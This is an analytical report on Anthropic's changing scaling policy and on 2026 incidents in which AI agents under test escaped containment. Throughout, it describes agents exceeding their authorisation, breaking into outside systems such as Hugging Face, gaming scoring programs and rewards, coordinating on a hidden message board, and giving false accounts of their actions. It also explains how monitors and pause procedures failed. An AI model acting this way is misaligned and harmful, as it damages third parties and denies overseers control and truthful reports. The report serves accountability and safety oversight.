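Suppose the tests give a warning from 100 units and the danger begins at 600. In the worst case, staff test a model at 99 units, find nothing, and test it again at 396. The second test triggers the warning well below 600, which leaves time to stop training. Staff could also conclude that the tests had been too strict and write new ones, but Anthropic had to update the policy before it continued training.

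Anthropic's board of directors had to approve changes to the policy, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who can appoint some of the directors. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the chief executive and a member of staff called the Responsible Scaling Officer judged whether a model had reached a threshold and whether the safeguards were adequate. They had to tell the board and the Trust before releasing a model, but did not need permission from either.

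### The first year's lapses

In the 15 October 2024 entry on its public page of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) disclosed four ways it had fallen short in the policy's first year. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late. It had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without updating the policy, although it thought the wording was ambiguous. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one field, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin.

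Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, which is probably true of the three days. The last two lapses matter more because they could make a model look safer than it was. If the real margin in that field was only threefold, the danger in the example above would begin at 300 units, and a model could pass that point before the next test at 396.

On the same day, Anthropic published version 2.0, which extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic said the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. This is plausible, given how much OpenAI's testers complained about short deadlines. An extra week would have fixed the lateness, so the doubling suggests that the quality of the tests was the main reason. But a longer interval lets more untested improvements accumulate.

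The new version also required staff to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold, instead of relying on a fixed list of tests. If they could not, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. This was stricter in one respect, because doubt now counted against the model, but it also left more to the judgement of the two people who decided whether the case was good enough.

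### The security standard before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 as its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Eight days earlier, it had changed what the ASL-3 security standard required.

The standard was meant to make theft of a model's weights very difficult for most attackers. Until 14 May, it excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning certain employees who were working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all "sophisticated insiders", which a footnote defined as anyone who had standing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer covered the employees who could probably steal the weights most easily. Anthropic still promised controls against insiders without such access.

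Anthropic called this a minor revision. In the changelog, it argued that the main danger at ASL-3 was large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. It said these people were more likely to get such a model by bypassing its safeguards than through theft, and that few employees were capable of stealing the weights anyway. This argument about risk is reasonable, but how minor the change was depends on how many people had access or could ask for it, and Anthropic gave no number in the footnote.

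The timing is harder to defend. The argument was just as strong in October 2024 and March 2025, when Anthropic also revised the policy. Anthropic does not say in the changelog whether it would have met the older standard by launch day. If so, it could easily have waited until after the launch to make the change.

In other respects, the rule worked much as Anthropic had hoped. Since its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company had expected to need stronger protections soon, and its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards it prepared in advance. Anthropic then launched Opus 4 with these safeguards as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them. The company later wrote that the policy had pushed it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

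Anthropic reached ASL-3 without having settled what the next level would require. In 2023 it had promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. In March 2025 it dropped the general form of this promise, arguing that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. By May it had defined thresholds beyond ASL-3, including one for help to state weapons programmes, but it left the safeguards for that threshold to "a future update".

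### When tests stopped giving clear answers

The rule relied on tests to establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. By early 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of the quick biology tests it could run. According to Anthropic (2026), the company could therefore no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the test results did not establish that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but its results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

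Another threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, Anthropic published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for its most capable models.

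When a threshold is defined by a job, it is natural to ask the people who do that job whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic's researchers can probably compare a model with a junior colleague better than any exam can, but a staff survey would be weak evidence on its own. The respondents would work for the company and might know how much a "yes" would hurt it. Someone who believed that a model does most of a junior researcher's work could also truthfully answer that it cannot do all of it. A survey would be more convincing if staff answered anonymously and the company had decided beforehand how many "yes" answers would count as crossing the threshold.

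### Version 3.0 and the conditional pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the previous version on 24 February 2026, two weeks after the decision on Opus 4.6. It contains two sets of safeguards. Anthropic plans to carry out the first set, which includes maintaining its existing ASL-3 protections, whatever its competitors do. The second set contains stricter recommendations that Anthropic thinks the whole industry would need to follow to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

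The old promise to pause applied regardless of what other companies did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also describes it as covering both development and deployment. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises a delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
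|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | Delay until it at least matches them |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

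Anthropic makes no promise to delay if its competitors are close and their safeguards are weak, even though the prospect of this situation led it to rewrite the policy. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened.

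Every developer can use this argument. Anthropic recognized this in 2023, when it wrote that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." It called accepting such a risk because others do a race to the bottom. The 2023 exception for a rogue state also required an extreme emergency and talks with governments, but under the new policy ordinary commercial competition is enough.

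Anthropic gave two other reasons for the rewrite. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act, but ambiguous test results made a poor case for action, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It also thought that a company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. For example, the research institute RAND had judged that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic said that defining these levels so that they were easy to meet would have undermined the policy's intent.

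Anthropic has replaced fixed requirements with a roadmap of safety goals, which "are not hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months. It doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model, though it promises to discuss how a significantly more capable model changes the analysis. Under the 2023 policy, the tests could in effect block a model, since one that crossed a threshold had to wait for its safeguards. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually weigh the evidence and decide whether to go ahead. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors are already creating, the board and the Trust must also approve the Risk Report.

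Outside experts must also publicly review some Risk Reports, and they may criticise the company openly. Anthropic requires this review only when a report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information, and it said in February that its models did not yet need one. Anthropic deals with the California and New York laws in a separate compliance document, so a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy may not be a breach of those laws.

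### Safety tests that reached real organisations

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its own safety testing had caused harm. During cybersecurity tests, three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

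The targets in such tests are supposed to be fictional. Irregular, an outside company, provided the test environments, and Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access. The models did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

The earliest incidents took place in April. Anthropic began looking for them on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a breach during one of its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 test runs, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. The evidence was apparently easy to find once Anthropic looked. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. It reached two of the organisations before publishing its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

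The misunderstanding is a case of structural secrecy between two companies. Each could assume that the other had closed the internet connection, and nobody checked before the tests began, though neither company was hiding it. Anthropic wrote that it or Irregular could have caught the problem by verifying the connections, watching the tests as they ran or reading the records more thoroughly. The tests were meant to measure what the models could do without the safeguards that protect ordinary users, so Anthropic had switched those safeguards off, which left the test environment as almost the only protection.

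Anthropic had thought of a suitable precaution three years earlier. The 2023 policy required the company, once it had ASL-3 models, to keep records of internal use, including red teaming, and to monitor those records for "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions". In October 2024, Anthropic replaced such details with more general requirements, which for safety testing were access controls and monitoring. It is unclear whether the original wording would have covered tests in another company's environment, or whether Anthropic would have monitored the records quickly enough to stop an intrusion.

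Another incident suggests that closing the internet connection would not have solved the whole problem. On 4 August, the British government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests. This time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

### The repairs

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, describes the company's response. Anthropic had paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models by outside testers, and briefly its own, then restarted both under new rules. A program now monitors for attempts to leave a test environment, blocks them and alerts a person. Outside testers must by default cut off internet access, check that it is off before every test, tell the model what it may and may not touch, and monitor the test as it runs.

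The company also paused some reinforcement learning for several weeks. In this type of training, a model practises tasks in simulated settings, called environments, and earns rewards for success. If an environment is faulty, the model can learn to cheat, and Anthropic suspects that this contributed to the incidents. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were still paused pending review or a better monitoring program.

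The same account describes an earlier breakdown of review. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than its staff and software could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month, and during that time flagged more than 10% of those in use for cheating, broken tasks or other faults. Even afterwards, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

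As part of an effort that began in early April, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. The effort cannot have been a response to what the company discovered in July. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work by early summer. Anthropic acknowledged that the effort had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The first intrusions therefore took place in a month when the company was devoting many engineers to security, but in a part of its work that the effort did not cover.

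Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) based its report of the pauses on Anthropic's own post, so it doesn't independently confirm them. Anthropic said it planned a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR would be further removed from the events than Anthropic, but it also introduced the kind of policy that the Responsible Scaling Policy is based on.

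Anthropic became more critical of its own work as it reviewed the incidents. On 30 July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour. A month later it identified both problems, and said the behavioural faults included the models being willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". (Misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended.) Anthropic has since added tests for this behaviour.

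### Loosened or corrected

Anthropic narrowed the security standard just before it first had to meet it, and gave up the unconditional pause when it was struggling to rule out that its models had reached the next threshold. This timing fits a sceptic's expectation that a company will loosen its own rules once they start to constrain it. But it would look much the same if Anthropic had only been learning from experience, because a company often discovers that a requirement is badly written when it first has to apply it.

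The direction of the changes is more informative. A company that was only correcting mistakes should sometimes find that a rule was too weak. Anthropic did add a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and one for state weapons programmes in March 2025, and in April 2026 it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Since version 3.0, however, it has mostly added requirements to write, publish or submit material for review, and the main requirement it gave up was an obligation to stop.

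The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview counts in Anthropic's favour. In February 2026 the company discarded three days of the model's training after noticing that the model had learned to game its rewards. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic said in early April that it would not release the model publicly because of cybersecurity concerns. Access was still limited in June, when the company opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, which covers a pause affecting the company's latest models later that month.

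The thresholds in version 3.0 did not require Anthropic to restrict Mythos, because they cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic had given itself more freedom to release models, yet it held this one back within weeks, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it rewrote the policy only to release models faster. However, anyone using the thresholds to predict Anthropic's decisions would have been wrong about Mythos. The restriction was at Anthropic's discretion, so the company could also lift it when it chose.

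Anthropic's published admissions also support the view that it learns from its mistakes, particularly those of 2024, which concerned lapses that outsiders could hardly have discovered. The July disclosure is weaker evidence of openness, because Anthropic began the review only after OpenAI's announcement and had to tell the affected organisations anyway.

The two explanations seem to fit different changes. The longer testing interval looks like an honest correction, since Anthropic had tried the shorter one and could explain what went wrong. The exclusion of insiders looks more like a rule adjusted to fit a launch, although the argument for it may be sound. Anthropic can't easily say it failed to foresee the cost of a pause, because in 2023 it promised to arrange its finances for one. What it had learned since then was mostly how little governments and competitors were willing to do.

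Anthropic could make changes to the policy easier to judge by separating them from its launches. Under version 3.0, the company can publish a change on the day it takes effect. It could instead announce any looser requirement three months in advance and keep applying the old one in the meantime. In May 2025, this would have given outsiders time to ask how many employees had access to the weights, and Anthropic would have had to meet the original standard for Opus 4 or delay its release.

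## The safety evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Anthropic began searching for intrusions by its own models in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed a much larger one by OpenAI's models. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The test was part of OpenAI's safety review and was meant to measure how dangerous its models' hacking abilities were, but it caused the kind of harm whose risk it was supposed to assess.

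OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble since late May, but before the attack, none of these signs led the company to pause its hacking tests for more than about two days.

### A test of hacking ability

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into software through a particular flaw. OpenAI explained in an August 2026 technical report that such tests help it choose the safeguards a model needs before release. Like Anthropic, OpenAI switched off safeguards for its hacking tests, including the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. It relied on a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass the test.

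The agents took four private code repositories, some internal data and a large number of passwords and keys. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells with more safeguards.

METR and the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation. About 700 of them joined the attack.

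The test's design contributed to the breach. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break in the intended way. That estimate is probably compatible with the 22% of tasks never solved, because OpenAI's scoring program did not check which flaw an agent had used, so agents could "solve" some impossible tasks by other means. OpenAI seems to have examined the creators' warning only after the attack. If it had done so earlier, it could have removed the doubtful tasks or let agents report that a task was impossible.

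### The signals before the attack

In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board of this kind and agents reaching the internet without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI has not said which team this was, whom the team told, or whether the team had the power to stop anything. The information evidently did not reach the leaders responsible for security incidents, who still did not know about the message board in early July.

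The delay also mattered because OpenAI was training the research model during the weeks when agents could use the message board. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind that model and found that agents had shared data without permission increasingly often as training went on. Stopping to fix the environment in May might therefore have changed how the model behaved in July.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and discovered that the agents were using a message board. They had most of the important facts when they considered whether to stop the run, and the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary.

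OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. An alarm about hacking may have seemed normal during a hacking test. The staff may also have had no rule for when to stop a test. In August, OpenAI promised to specify which behaviour requires escalation and who decides on a pause, so its existing rules were presumably unclear.

The agents' activity continued for another week, until it knocked out an internal software service late on 4 July. Responders opened a security incident the next day and found that the agents had gained administrator control of the service. This was no longer easy to mistake for normal test behaviour. The responders took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt the service. They also reported a flaw to the software's maker. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

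The July responders treated the incident as a break-in through faulty software and repaired the software. But their on-call colleagues had identified the message board eight days earlier, and another team had noticed forbidden internet access in May. Anyone who had put the three observations together would have seen that agents had been getting around restrictions for weeks, and would probably have expected them to look for another route once OpenAI closed this one. OpenAI says the leaders in charge did not know about the message board. No one seems to have hidden it from them, which makes this a clear case of structural secrecy. By 8 July, agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board.

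The late-May observation may have looked minor among everything else a large company's monitors and researchers notice, and its importance is easy to overrate in hindsight. That excuse is weaker for 5 July, when OpenAI knew that agents had seized control of one of its systems. The company has not explained why it considered two days of repairs enough to restart the tests, or who approved the restart.

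OpenAI's technical report says that some of these early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published the same day, says they "should have", and admits that weaknesses in escalating early warnings contributed to the incident. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the technical report contains none of the employees' reasoning. This is a serious omission, because the reasons for the decision of 27 June would show whether OpenAI needed better rules, better information or different people on call.

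### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI's timeline lists no internal alert between the 7 July restart and 19 July, although the whole attack on Hugging Face took place in that time. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

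OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI's security staff knew from the announcement that the attacker was an AI agent, and less than two weeks earlier they had dealt with agents that took over an internal service. Even so, nobody found the connection for another three days. OpenAI had no particular reason to assume that it was responsible, because many other people operate capable agents, but what its staff already knew gave it a reason to check.

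The monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. During that time, the agents gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's research computers.

The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that two of the credentials matched ones stolen in the attack. OpenAI discovered its part in the breach because agents had also attacked OpenAI. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems after 13 July, the discovery might have taken longer, though Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

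OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened. It told Hugging Face the same day, blocked ExploitGym from running and announced its role publicly on 21 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

### Why the product safeguards did not cover the test

OpenAI tested the agents without several safeguards that protect customers who use its agents. Classifiers block dangerous requests, and a system prompt tells the agent to stay within the limits of its task. In some products, a second model reviews risky actions before the agent carries them out. Separately, OpenAI had internal monitors that check an agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works, for signs of misbehaviour.

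OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the classifiers, since they would have prevented the measurement. That reason does not explain why it left out the chain-of-thought monitors, because a monitor that only reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person does not make the agent any worse at hacking. OpenAI says that it already monitored many of its largest training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but that the monitors did not run on these evaluations. The second model that reviews risky actions would have spoiled the test if it had blocked everything that looked like an attack, but OpenAI might have been able to set it to block only actions aimed at systems outside the test.

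The breach probably happened partly because developers add many safeguards only shortly before launch. OpenAI never intended to release the research model, so it would never have reached that stage. Yet the agents running on it could do harm as soon as OpenAI gave them tools and a computer. A company that assumes danger begins at release will tend to protect its tests less than its products, even though it has deliberately made the models in those tests less restrained.

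OpenAI has since tried to estimate how much the missing protections would have helped. When it gave agents ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software, their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. But Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and a hundredfold reduction in the 700 attackers would still leave about seven. Those seven might never have found one another, though it's also possible that a single agent would have been enough to cause a breach.

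OpenAI also claims that the chain-of-thought monitoring it had in August would have alerted its security team "more than a day before" the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". But by August OpenAI had improved the monitors specifically at recognising the behaviour in this incident, so the ones it had in July might have missed more. A fairer test would use records of a different incident that OpenAI had not used to improve the monitors.

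The claim also concerns an alert, but responders had already received one on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, and the run continued. An extra day of warning would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the test.

### The staff who asked for more monitoring

Two OpenAI employees asked for better monitoring months before the attack, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (Sheera Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 29 September 2026). They emailed top executives because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the article, the executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said that no additional security measures followed.

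Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company was committed to safety, took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He added that it recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some AI development. In the remarks the newspaper printed, he did not deny that the exchange took place or defend the executives' answer.

The report is fairly strong evidence of production pressure because the journalists saw the messages instead of relying on someone's memory of them. It is better documented than the similar complaints about GPT-4o in 2024. However, the Times does not give exact dates or identify the executives who replied. Employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many of the everyday decisions about security, but it does not say that either man wrote the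 reply. The Times discloses in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

It is less certain that pressure to release models on time caused the attack. The model behind most of it was not waiting for release, and OpenAI (2026) stated in July that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. A launch date therefore cannot directly explain why OpenAI was in a hurry to test that model. But research models and future products went through the same kinds of tests, so skipping monitoring to save time on one would have left the other unmonitored too. The emails matter mainly because they show that the gap was known before the attack, which makes it hard for OpenAI to claim that it could only have learned of the gap from the attack itself.

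The executives' answer also shows how a company can treat a test as one more task on the schedule. They would probably not have used a lack of time to justify releasing a model to customers without safeguards.

### What the outside investigators could examine

The report by Wijk and colleagues is independent in several respects. They took no payment. They spent six days at OpenAI, spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers and received more than a thousand unedited records of agents at work. OpenAI invited them back twice when they needed more data. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the omissions they point out.

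OpenAI limited what Wijk and colleagues could investigate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. They give 26 June as the official starting date, but nearly all their data came from 7 July or later. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. They did not see the company's technical report before OpenAI published it.

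As a result, the outsiders examined the agents' decisions but not the staff's. OpenAI is the only source for what its employees saw in late May, why the on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June and what the leaders knew on 5 July. The emails the Times obtained add some internal evidence, but they concern an earlier decision.

Where the two reports overlap, they agree on most of the facts but differ in emphasis. OpenAI first said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents already had an answer but wrongly believed that the scoring program would reject it because they had cheated to get it. OpenAI's August post largely accepts this explanation.

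The fix depends on what the agents were trying to do. If they were only trying to get the answers, keeping the answers off the internet would have removed much of their motive. If they were trying to deceive the scoring program because their tasks were impossible, a similar test could produce the same behaviour wherever the answers were stored.

The technical report calls the incident an "outlier scenario" involving a rare combination of events. That description fits the scale of the attack, which neither company had seen before, but fits the underlying behaviour less well. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* notes that, by OpenAI's account, the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier.

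The three outside investigators had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed errors in its work and acknowledged that they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. This weakness in the investigation was unrelated to OpenAI's restrictions.

Before the investigation at OpenAI, METR had called for independent inquiries into the root causes of such incidents, The Decoder reported. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, wanted neutral investigators to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash. An investigator with that access could have interviewed the on-call staff and read the messages they exchanged on 27 June.

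### The repairs and the failure of 20 September

OpenAI announced its fixes on 26 August. It made chain-of-thought monitoring compulsory for every test and reinforcement learning run in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting dangerous behaviour. In the most severe cases they page someone at any hour, and the responders must pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also promised a central procedure for incidents, with clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve its restart.

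The duty to pause is probably the most important of these changes, because it reverses the default. On 27 June the run continued because nobody had a sufficient reason to stop it, whereas under the new rule someone would have needed a reason to let it continue. Responders no longer have to understand a behaviour before they act on it, which is useful when nobody has seen that behaviour before.

The new arrangements partly failed less than a month later, on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) and Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* give the details from OpenAI's report.

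| What OpenAI had planned | What happened on 20 September |
|---|---|
| Notify staff within 30 minutes | The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later |
| Develop automatic shutdown for severe cases | The run did not stop automatically, although staff expected it to |
| Pause after 30 minutes unless the alarm is clearly false | Someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement |
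| Make clear who can stop a run | Staff were confused about whether they should stop it |

Detection was much faster in September than in July, when agents had been on the internet for eleven days before an alert led OpenAI to stop them. In September, a person knew within about 20 minutes. The delay came afterwards, as it had in June, when someone had to decide whether to end the run.

The automatic shutdown may even have made that decision harder. Business Standard reports that the confusion arose because the run had not stopped by itself. Staff who expect a dangerous run to stop automatically can reasonably assume that a run that is still going is not dangerous. OpenAI could tell responders to stop the run themselves if the automatic system has not done so within a few minutes. It could also hold unannounced drills, in which a harmless run triggers a severe alert, and measure how long people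 take to stop it.

OpenAI may not have broken its own rule, since the duty to pause applies only to the most severe alerts and the company called this incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones. The agent sent fewer than two dozen questions to the chatbot and apparently damaged nothing. But if the run continued because the alert was not considered severe enough, the rule has the same weakness as the labels "experimental" and "frontier", because someone must classify the alert before the duty applies. That classification is hardest in the first half-hour, when staff know least about what the agent is doing.

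The restrictions had also failed soon after OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August to strengthen its research environments and have red teams attack them. The July repairs had failed even sooner, with agents back on the internet within about a day of the restart. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent such incidents as agents become more capable. Each repair closes the routes that staff know about, but a persistent agent can try many others. This is a reason to put more effort into training agents to give up on impossible tasks, which OpenAI says it is doing, and into stopping them quickly when they don't.

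OpenAI wrote that it had judged the September run safe on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. Monitoring did catch it, and the harm was small. OpenAI seems to have given less thought to what would happen between the alert and the stop. It has since halted the run permanently and added two separate barriers, either of which it says would have blocked the agent. It also stopped training its most capable models, the second such halt in three months according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

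## When review delayed or stopped a release: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's safety review delayed its flagship model GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 and stopped the release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September. To find out why reviews fail, we have to compare the failures with cases like these. If a company hurried one release but held back another when both had a fixed launch date or a close competitor, something else must explain the difference.

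### Four weeks in August

On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that its upcoming model GPT-6 Astra might have reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023, well before its models came near this level.

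In August, with only preliminary results, OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra that failed to meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring every agent that ran on the model. In June, on-call staff had let a hacking test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios wrote that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risk.

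On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The largest planned training run was still on hold, as was much other work on Astra. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, and said the security changes had caused "great cost and delays". Those figures come from OpenAI, but a company that wanted only the appearance of review would have chosen measures that used fewer resources and caused less delay.

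The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected web browser and ran commands on the host computer.

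Two days later OpenAI released the model. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first, and trained the ordinary version to refuse more requests. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

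OpenAI could therefore still release the model despite its Critical rating, but it first had to judge its own safeguards sufficient. The length of the delay is unclear because OpenAI had not announced a release date. The release came only 27 days after the first announcement, and some of that time would have passed anyway.

The evidence for the safeguards was mixed. OpenAI had placed decoy targets around the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the British AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. These attacks reach a victim through software it relies on. Both results can be right because a model may learn to behave well in situations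 like the last accident and still behave badly in others.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision. OpenAI had designed the model to do longer tasks with less supervision and had planned to add it to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October.

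*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it told users what it had done. In some tests the model carried on without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, or gave a false account of its actions.

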